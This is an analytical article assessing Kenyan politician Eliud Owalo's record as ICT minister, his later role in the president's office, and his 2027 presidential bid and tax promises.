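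William Kabogo, a later ICT Cabinet Secretary, said in 2026 that only 12% of 6,000 services were fully digitised, according to Nyarangi in *Kabogo*. That is about 720 services, whereas Owalo had called 5,084 "fully-digitalised" three years earlier. Kabogo's total included county governments, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same services, but a gap that wide must come mostly from his much stricter definition.

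Owalo's count leaves out, for example, the manual work behind online services. Mary Kerema, the government's ICT Secretary, said in September 2026 that "our backend is still pretty manual": people file a form online and officials then process it by hand. *Kenya Has 22,000 Digital Services but Still Face a Manual Backend* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that passport applicants still bring paper copies of documents the state already holds.

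The revenue claim needs a similar correction. In December 2022 the government announced that people would have to pay for all its services through eCitizen and ordered the closure of more than 1,130 separate mobile-payment accounts. eCitizen's total then began to include money that agencies had been collecting elsewhere. Some of the increase may be new income, since officials say the single account stopped theft and leakage. Comparing the agencies' total fee income before and after the change would show how much.

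### Who ran eCitizen?

Owalo said his ministry had taken over the platform and was leading the digitisation, but at least two other departments had a large part in it. Julius Bitok, the top civil servant for immigration and citizen services in the Interior ministry, announced most of the figures for services and revenue. The Treasury controlled the single payment account, according to the Office of the President's *PRESIDENT RUTO UNVEILS ONLINE GOVERNMENT SERVICES*, and the National Treasury's *E-Citizen* describes one of the Treasury's units as the manager of the portal.

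Others have claimed the same achievement. Radio Generation's *eCitizen platform collects Sh1 billion daily, says Director General* quotes eCitizen's director general as saying that "we managed to onboard over 5,040 services within six months" of his own appointment. Agencies also moved their services online because Ruto had ordered them to, and at the end of 2024 he was still giving 34 of them a week to comply. Owalo's "I digitalised" overstates his role, although he was the minister most publicly associated with the 2023 relaunch and deserves some of the credit for it.

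The split also matters when things go wrong. In late July 2023, about four weeks after the relaunch, a cyberattack jammed eCitizen and blocked access to services, according to a later report in The Standard. Owalo publicly confirmed the attack and said that no data had been lost. By the following year, Bitok's department was assuring users that the security problems were over. The immigration department responded again in November 2026, when it began investigating reports of unauthorised access to eCitizen data, according to allAfrica. Meanwhile, the Treasury was pushing a plan to run the platform itself, Githinji reported in *National Treasury pushes new regulations, plan to run e-Citizen*.

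### Was his the least corrupt ministry?

Owalo says that the Ethics and Anti-Corruption Commission (EACC) found his ministry to be the least corrupt in government. The claim is based on the commission's 2023 survey, in which 0.1% of respondents named the ICT ministry as the one most prone to corruption, the lowest share of any ministry. The Interior ministry had 47.1%, according to The Star's *Ministry of Interior most prone to corruption* (2024). Nation's *EACC names Interior as most corrupt ministry* also described ICT as the least corrupt.

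But the commission had asked members of the public for their opinion and had not investigated the ministries' books. EACC (2024) introduced the report as data on perceptions and levels of corruption. In a sample of 5,100, 0.1% is about five people. Tourism, the runner-up, had 0.2%, or about ten people, and a difference of five is too small to rank the two ministries.

The question also favours ministries that ordinary people rarely deal with. *Kenya’s Interior Ministry ranked most corrupt in new EACC report* (Wambi, 2025) reported that Interior, which is responsible for the police and identity documents, ranked most corrupt again in the next survey, with 47.8%. Few Kenyans need anything directly from the ICT ministry, and almost none of them would see corruption in a large fibre contract. The result is mildly good news for Owalo, but it is not evidence that his ministry's procurement was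 clean.

At the relaunch, Owalo had promised "no being slowed down by people between you and the service you want". Passport applications were on eCitizen, but the same survey found that people who paid a bribe for a passport in 2023 paid an average of Sh74,428, the second-highest figure for any service in Nation's report. Passports were not his department's responsibility, but the bribes show that putting a form online can change little if an official still controls the next step.

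### Foreign technology companies and AI

Owalo explained his approach to foreign partners in the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Eliud Owalo, Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of ICT and the Digital Economy, Kenya*, an interview for an Oxford University research project. He advised negotiators to start with a plan, set their limits, work out what the other side wants and stay flexible, because "hard stances hardly achieve much". He said contracts should include training for Kenyans and settle who owns the intellectual property. He also said Kenya took no side between China and the United States and would work with any country that had something useful to offer.

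Most of this is standard negotiating advice. When the interviewer asked for examples, Owalo named several foreign-backed projects but didn't describe a concession that Kenya had won or refused in any of them. He was more specific about the difficulties, including the cost of building infrastructure in Kenya and regulating companies based abroad.

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gave people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises. Large crowds queued for it in Nairobi after its global launch in July 2023. On 2 August the government suspended it over concerns about security and data protection. The Interior Cabinet Secretary, Kithure Kindiki, announced the suspension rather than Owalo, although Owalo's ministry covered data protection.

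In May 2024, during Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42 announced the largest foreign deal of Owalo's term, a $1 billion package of digital investment in Kenya. It would begin with a data centre at Olkaria running on geothermal power. Owalo's ministry was the Kenyan partner. The agreement was a letter of intent, and the deal was still only a plan when he left office two months later.

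AI was a small part of his public record as minister. He mentioned it once in the Oxford interview, as an example of what China had invested in, and none of the achievements The Star reported from his exit list involved AI. Kenya launched its first national AI strategy in March 2025, eight months after he left the ministry. The strategy, a policy document without the force of law, covers 2025 to 2030 and concentrates on infrastructure, data and research.

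### Using the post in Luo Nyanza

Owalo was the only Cabinet Secretary from Luo Nyanza, and within months of taking office his work there extended well beyond ICT. In early 2023, Nation reported that he had personally led the distribution of government relief food in 23 of the region's 24 constituencies. Before Ruto visited that January, Owalo put up large billboards welcoming him in three counties. Ruto and most of the government's leadership then attended a thanksgiving at Owalo's home in Asembo, where Nation reported a crowd of more than 50,000.

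Critics accused him of showmanship, and analysts told The Standard (2023) that he hoped to succeed Odinga as the region's leader. He was certainly courting Odinga's MPs, and met Caroli Omondi, his opponent in the old dispute over the polling agents' money. Owalo said after the meeting that "our agenda is sustainable economic development". An unnamed ally told The Standard much the same, but admitted that Owalo's supporters would not mind if his influence grew.

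The charge is convincing for the food and the billboards, which had nothing to do with his ministry, but weaker for the Wi-Fi programme. The first 17 hotspots were spread over six counties, only two of them in Luo Nyanza, and he later launched others from the coast to the Rift Valley. ODM politicians in the region were also less hostile than one might expect. James Orengo, the governor of Siaya and a longtime Odinga ally, said at the thanksgiving that the county was better off with Owalo in Ruto's Cabinet.

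Nation judged at the time that his prospects would depend on what he delivered to the region. Two of his early hotspots there were at Ahero, in Kisumu county, and Bondo, the Odinga family's home area in Siaya, but neither was working by April 2024. A barber in Bondo told the paper that the hotspot there had been the first in the county and the first to break down.

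## Why did he lose the ministry, and what has he done since?

Owalo lost the ICT ministry on 11 July 2024, when Ruto dismissed almost his entire Cabinet after weeks of protest. Ruto gave no reason specific to Owalo. He later reappointed some of the dismissed ministers but not Owalo, so the collective dismissal only partly explains why Owalo lost the ministry.

### The July 2024 dissolution

The protests began over the 2024 Finance Bill, Kenya's yearly tax law, which would have raised many taxes. Young people, soon known as the Gen Z protesters, organised largely online and without party leaders. On 25 June crowds broke into parliament after MPs passed the bill, and police shot protesters dead. The next day Ruto refused to sign the bill, but the demonstrations went on. By July the protesters were angry about poor governance as well as taxes, according to DW's *Kenya's Ruto dismisses Cabinet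 after protests* (2024).

In *Changes in the National Government Executive* (2024), Ruto dismissed the Attorney General, Justin Muturi, and every Cabinet Secretary except Mudavadi, who was also foreign minister. He said he had acted after listening to Kenyans and after a "holistic appraisal" of his Cabinet's performance. The Standard reported that the deputy president, Rigathi Gachagua, also kept his post. According to The Star's *Ruto gazettes dismissal of his Cabinet* (2024), the official notice declared 21 Cabinet Secretaries' posts vacant and temporarily put Mudavadi in charge of all of them.

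The statement did not criticise the ICT ministry, and Ruto listed its work among his government's successes, citing 17,000 services online and 274 digital hubs "up and running". This is weak evidence that he was satisfied with Owalo, because he also praised progress in farming, schools and health care, and the ministers for all three lost their jobs permanently.

Ruto named his first 11 replacements eight days later. *On the Constitution of the National Government Cabinet* (Ruto, 2024) lists several of the people he had just dismissed as nominees, including Kithure Kindiki for the Interior ministry and Aden Duale for defence. He gave Owalo's ministry to Margaret Ndung'u. In the end, 12 of the 21 did not return, according to Nation's *Ex-CS Owalo*.

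The new Cabinet also included five opposition politicians. Ruto said the crisis called for a "broad-based" government drawing on all parts of the country. He also badly needed allies, and Odinga could bring him a party with many MPs. In return, ODM politicians gained important ministries, including the Treasury and energy.

That bargain probably made Owalo less useful to Ruto. He had been valuable partly because Ruto had so few allies in Luo Nyanza. The new Treasury and energy ministers, John Mbadi and Opiyo Wandayi, were ODM men from Homa Bay and Siaya. With Odinga's lieutenants in Cabinet, Ruto had much less need for a Luo minister who had lost two contests in Kibra. Ruto has never said this, and he filled the ICT post before announcing the ODM ministers, but it explains Owalo's exclusion better than the official statements do.

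Owalo's own account is vaguer. In an interview some months later he said that "we have had a communication deficit in the past". Nation took him to be suggesting that this had cost him his job, but he was answering a question about what the government was doing differently since the protests. When the paper asked how he had felt about being dropped, he replied that choosing a Cabinet was the president's prerogative and that any student of strategy adjusts to changed conditions. If poor communication was the cause, he was partly to blame, because he was the minister for information and communications. He counted starting work on a national communication strategy among his achievements.

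### Deputy Chief of Staff

Owalo was out of government for only a few weeks. In August 2024 Ruto made him Deputy Chief of Staff for Performance and Delivery Management, a new post in the president's office. Its work came from the public service ministry, which had traditionally managed officials' performance and had more recently taken over the tracking of government projects from Mudavadi's office. Owalo said that moving both functions to the president's office would give them "more teeth".

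The performance side of the job consisted mainly of contracts. Owalo's office agreed targets with the Attorney General and each Cabinet Secretary, including his successor at ICT. Ruto signed the contracts with them on 19 November 2024, four months after Owalo lost his ministry. Owalo's staff were to assess the ministers against those targets at the end of June 2025. He also wanted a law to make the results enforceable, but it was still a draft.

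As part of his delivery role, he monitored public projects, reported on their progress and stepped in when they stalled. Ruto's office later added public sector reform and the president's priority initiatives to his duties.

Unlike a Cabinet Secretary, Owalo now had no ministry to run, and the National Assembly had not voted on his appointment. He could press other people's departments to act, but he depended on them or on Ruto to follow through. When Nation told him that many saw the move as a demotion, he answered that Kenyans were too preoccupied with the pecking order and that he would have refused a job he was unhappy with. It was a demotion in rank, but setting targets and checking results was much closer to his consulting work than running the ICT ministry had been.

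He spent much of his time travelling. Kenya News Agency's *Owalo inspects Govt infrastructure projects at the coast* (2025) covers a tour of Mombasa and Lamu he made while he still held his first title. By mid-2025 he was Deputy Chief of Staff for Delivery and Government Efficiency. It is unclear how much his duties changed with the title.

One inspection shows fairly well what the job involved. On 26 June 2025 he led a delegation around projects in Nyamira county, according to Mbaka (2025), in *Owalo inspects key government projects in Nyamira*. It was part of a week-long tour that also took in neighbouring Kisii, with engineers and local officials comparing the recorded progress of each project with what was on the site. Their findings, as given in KBC's *Contractors risk blacklisting for stalling public projects, warns Owalo*, included:

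| Project | Cost | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Nyansiongo market, Nyamira | Sh195 million | 98% |
| Borabu roads, Nyamira (60 km) | Sh3.4 billion | 16.9% |
| Kisii bypass, second phase | Sh847 million | 32% |
| Kisii Cancer Centre | not given | 6% |

Ruto had visited the cancer centre that January and been unimpressed. Five months later, work had still barely begun, and officials blamed the contractor's lack of capacity. Owalo said some firms quoted unrealistically low prices to win more contracts than they could handle, and that he would recommend blacklisting those that kept failing. He also insisted that official records must match the physical evidence, though his own count of Wi-Fi hotspots would probably not have met that standard.

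There is little sign that the warning led to anything. KBC named no contractor he had acted against. On 21 July, in Busia, he threatened a crackdown on contractors and civil servants who used political connections to get contracts, according to K24 Digital's *Owalo announces crackdown on contractors delaying projects* (2025). That December he again promised to recommend blacklisting, this time for contractors who took the money and deliberately left the work unfinished, according to Atieno's *Government threatens to blacklist contractors for delayed projects* (2025). Some projects may have moved faster because he was watching them, but only later completion figures for the same sites could show that.

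### Was the post lawful?

A court case about other jobs in the president's office later raised doubts about Owalo's former job there. On 22 January 2026, 11 days after he left, the High Court struck down the offices of 21 presidential advisers. According to Kenya Law's summary of the ruling, *Katiba Institute v Attorney General & 2 others* (2026), a president may create a public office only on the recommendation of the Public Service Commission. The judge, Bahati Mwamuye, found that the commission had merely approved names sent to it without properly assessing the workload or the cost, and that the public had no say.

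The ruling did not decide whether Owalo's post was lawful. In a television interview six days later, he stressed that he had been deputy chief of staff, "not advisor by the way", according to People Daily's *It was no longer tenable* (2026). But the judge also gave the commission 90 days to audit every office created in the president's executive office since August 2022 and abolish the unconstitutional ones, according to *High Court Declares Offices of Presidential Advisors Unconstitutional*, a statement by Katiba Institute, which brought the case. Owalo's post dated from August 2024, so the audit should have covered it. Its lawfulness would depend on how the commission had handled his appointment.

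### Declaring and resigning on the same day

Owalo announced his run for president on 11 January 2026, at a Nomiya Church ceremony marking 106 years since the death of its founder, his grandfather Johanna Owalo. Church leaders openly endorsed him, according to Kenya News Agency's *Eliud Owalo resigns, declares bid for 2027 presidency* (2026). He complained that one party, evidently ODM, dominated the region's politics, and hinted that he would form his own party.

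A few hours later he resigned. In a social media post quoted by Oluoch (2026) in *Eliud Owalo resigns from Ruto's office after declaring 2027 presidential bid*, he wrote that his position was "no longer tenable" now that he was running. There had been signs that he would run, although Omondi (2026) called the declaration a surprise in *Owalo resigns after announcing plans to challenge Ruto*. A month earlier, while still in Ruto's office, Owalo had described the 2027 election as the start of Kenya's "third liberation", an economic one after independence and multiparty democracy. The Star's *Owalo tells off leaders obsessed with kingpin politics* (2025) reported those remarks when politicians were already discussing who would lead the region after Odinga's death.

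The reasons he gives for leaving have shifted somewhat. In the January television interview, he denied that he left out of frustration and said only that he would have done some things differently if the decisions had been his. By August, according to Nyathira, he was saying that he had left because of what he heard from people on his inspection tours. In The Star's September interview, which Ghanamma reprinted, he said Kenyans everywhere had told him they felt abandoned.

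The two explanations can both be true, but the later one is awkward for him because for 17 months he had been the official responsible for making sure government programmes reached those people.

Owalo has treated Ruto as a potential ally in his own bid for the presidency. On 22 April, on a radio station that broadcasts in Kalenjin, the language of Ruto's community, he asked the president to sit out the 2027 election and support him instead. He suggested that Ruto could return in 2032 and that he himself would serve only one term, according to Dawan Africa's *Owalo urges Ruto to back his 2027 presidential bid* (2026). He said it was Ruto's turn to repay him for his support in 2022, much as he had once told Luo voters that they owed Ruto a political debt.

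### The People's Prosperity Party and its programme

Owalo launched the PPP on 8 July 2026 at its Nairobi headquarters, Ustawi House. He calls its philosophy "Distributist Social Democracy", meaning that farmers, workers and small businesses should keep more of the wealth they produce, allAfrica reported. By September he claimed the party had offices in 30 of the 47 counties and officials in all 47.

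His main promises are about tax and the budget:

- a cut in income tax from 35% to 20%
- a cut in value added tax (VAT) from 16% to 10%
- a cut of five percentage points in corporate tax
- an end to digital taxes
- a budget with no deficit

He would also make primary school, day secondary school and public hospital treatment free, and order a forensic audit of the public debt. At the launch he promised that Kenya, which has never qualified for a football World Cup, would qualify for the next one.

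Reports of the launch differ on two of the tax proposals. The Star's *Owalo declares 2027 bid, says Kenya will qualify for World Cup* (2026) gave the new top rate of income tax as 29%, but 20% is more likely to be right because it appears in accounts from April, July and August and in the September interview. allAfrica reported that the VAT cut would apply only to "essential goods", which would make it much cheaper, but Owalo mentioned no such limit in September.

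Owalo's income tax promise is also incomplete because he has not set out the new tax bands. Under the bands Kenya adopted in 2023, only monthly income above Sh800,000 is taxed at 35%, while most middle-class salaries fall largely in a 30% band. A top rate of 20% makes sense only if the rates in the lower bands are cut too, and the cost depends heavily on the size of those cuts.

He has not shown how he would pay for all this either. In April, allAfrica reported that he would fund it through 27 million additional taxpayers, digital systems to stop revenue losses, and less wasteful spending, but he gave no figure for any of these. He has published no costing of the programme, and no independent body appears to have produced one.

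The 27 million new taxpayers are the least believable part of his plan, since Kenya had only about 22 million registered voters in 2022. He says he would first help these people earn enough to pay tax, which might work for some of them over many years, but the tax cuts would reduce revenue immediately. Taxable sales would have to grow by 60% for a 10% VAT rate to raise as much as the current 16% rate does.

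Cutting waste and corruption could save some money, and lower tax rates might encourage some businesses to start paying. But Ruto said in July 2024 that withdrawing the Finance Bill's tax increases would force his government to reorganise its budget. Owalo proposes to reduce taxes much further, spend more on schools and hospitals, and stop borrowing. Unless he produces figures, there is little reason to think he could do all three at once.

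### Where he stands in the race

Owalo barely registers in the polls. Politrack Africa polled 20,419 people in September, and the results reported by allAfrica add up to 100% without him, even though they include candidates with as little as 0.3%. James Orengo, the governor of Owalo's home county, had 0.4%.

The race between the leading candidates has since become closer. Edwin Sifuna, the senator for Nairobi and a former secretary general of ODM, became The Equitable Party's candidate in early October, allAfrica reported. In November TIFA Research put him and Ruto at 31% each, with 15% undecided and 1% for all the candidates it did not name combined, according to allAfrica. An Infotrak poll published on 1 December put Ruto at 37% and Sifuna at 29%. The other three candidates named in allAfrica's report on that poll were Kalonzo Musyoka, Fred Matiang'i and Gachagua, who has broken with Ruto.

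These reports don't say whether the pollsters offered Owalo's name to respondents, so his true support could be a little higher than reported, but it can't be much higher. He has eight months until the vote on 10 August 2027. Money may be another difficulty. He says he will ask ordinary Kenyans to lend a vehicle or a loudspeaker and will refuse donations from people who live off government tenders. Odoyo Owidi, a political analyst who thinks highly of Owalo's credentials, said in January that Owalo would struggle to turn them into votes without good funding.

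### Is he running to help Ruto?

Since the day after his declaration, some Kenyan politicians have suspected that Owalo is running to split the Luo vote on Ruto's behalf. Tony Gachoka, a former Odinga aide who worked with Owalo on the 2013 campaign, gave the fullest version in *'President' Owalo* (Odongo, 2026), arguing that Ruto had picked Owalo to win part of Luo Nyanza from ODM, which would weaken ODM in bargaining with him. Richard Onyonka, a senator allied to Matiang'i, was more cautious, saying that Kenyan presidential elections are always two-horse races and that people would see any other candidate as a spoiler.

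John Ochieng, an operative in Ruto's own party, UDA, said something similar. He told Otiso that the president needed a fallback in case his dealings with ODM failed, and that leaders aligned to Owalo could win seats in the region. This is the most interesting of these statements because it comes from the side that would benefit. However, Ochieng described how Owalo might be useful but did not say that Ruto had sent him.

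Others doubt that there is any plot. Millie Odhiambo, an MP from Homa Bay, thought Owalo was running for president to improve his chances of winning some other elected office. Barrack Muluka, who left the ANC in 2020, two days before Owalo, believed Owalo felt sidelined after the Gen Z protests brought new people into Ruto's circle.

Owalo calls the suspicion illogical. "I am not a William Ruto project," he said in the April radio interview (Rutto, 2026, *I'm ready to face off with Ruto in 2027, Owalo says*). He argues mainly that if he had wanted to help Ruto, he would have stayed in government and campaigned for him.

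This defence is weaker than it sounds. Owalo had already campaigned openly for Ruto in Luo Nyanza, and Ruto got less than 1% of the vote in Homa Bay. A rival candidate might attract voters there who would never choose Ruto, so someone who wanted to help the president could reasonably do it from outside. Owalo's claim to have worked with Ruto since 2019, which he repeated in September, doesn't help him either, given the old rumours about Kibra.

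Two better arguments support Owalo. The first is that a vote that moves from an opposition candidate to him brings Ruto no closer to the majority he needs to win in the first round. Such a vote could help Ruto only by stopping a rival from winning outright and so forcing a run-off. The second is that ODM may not be Ruto's opponent. It joined his government in 2024, and in January 2026 the two sides were discussing an election pact. If ODM backs Ruto, a Luo candidate who takes votes from it could hurt Ruto.

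Owalo may also have too few votes to matter. Luo Nyanza has roughly a tenth of Kenya's registered voters. Even if the 1% that TIFA recorded for unnamed candidates all supported him and lived there, he would have only about a tenth of the region's voters.

None of his critics has produced evidence, such as money or a meeting, of an arrangement with Ruto. Personal ambition, or a wish to have something to bargain with, would explain his candidacy just as well. He says he is willing to work with other leaders and expects the real coalitions to form around February 2027. If he then withdraws in Ruto's favour, the suspicion will look much more plausible.
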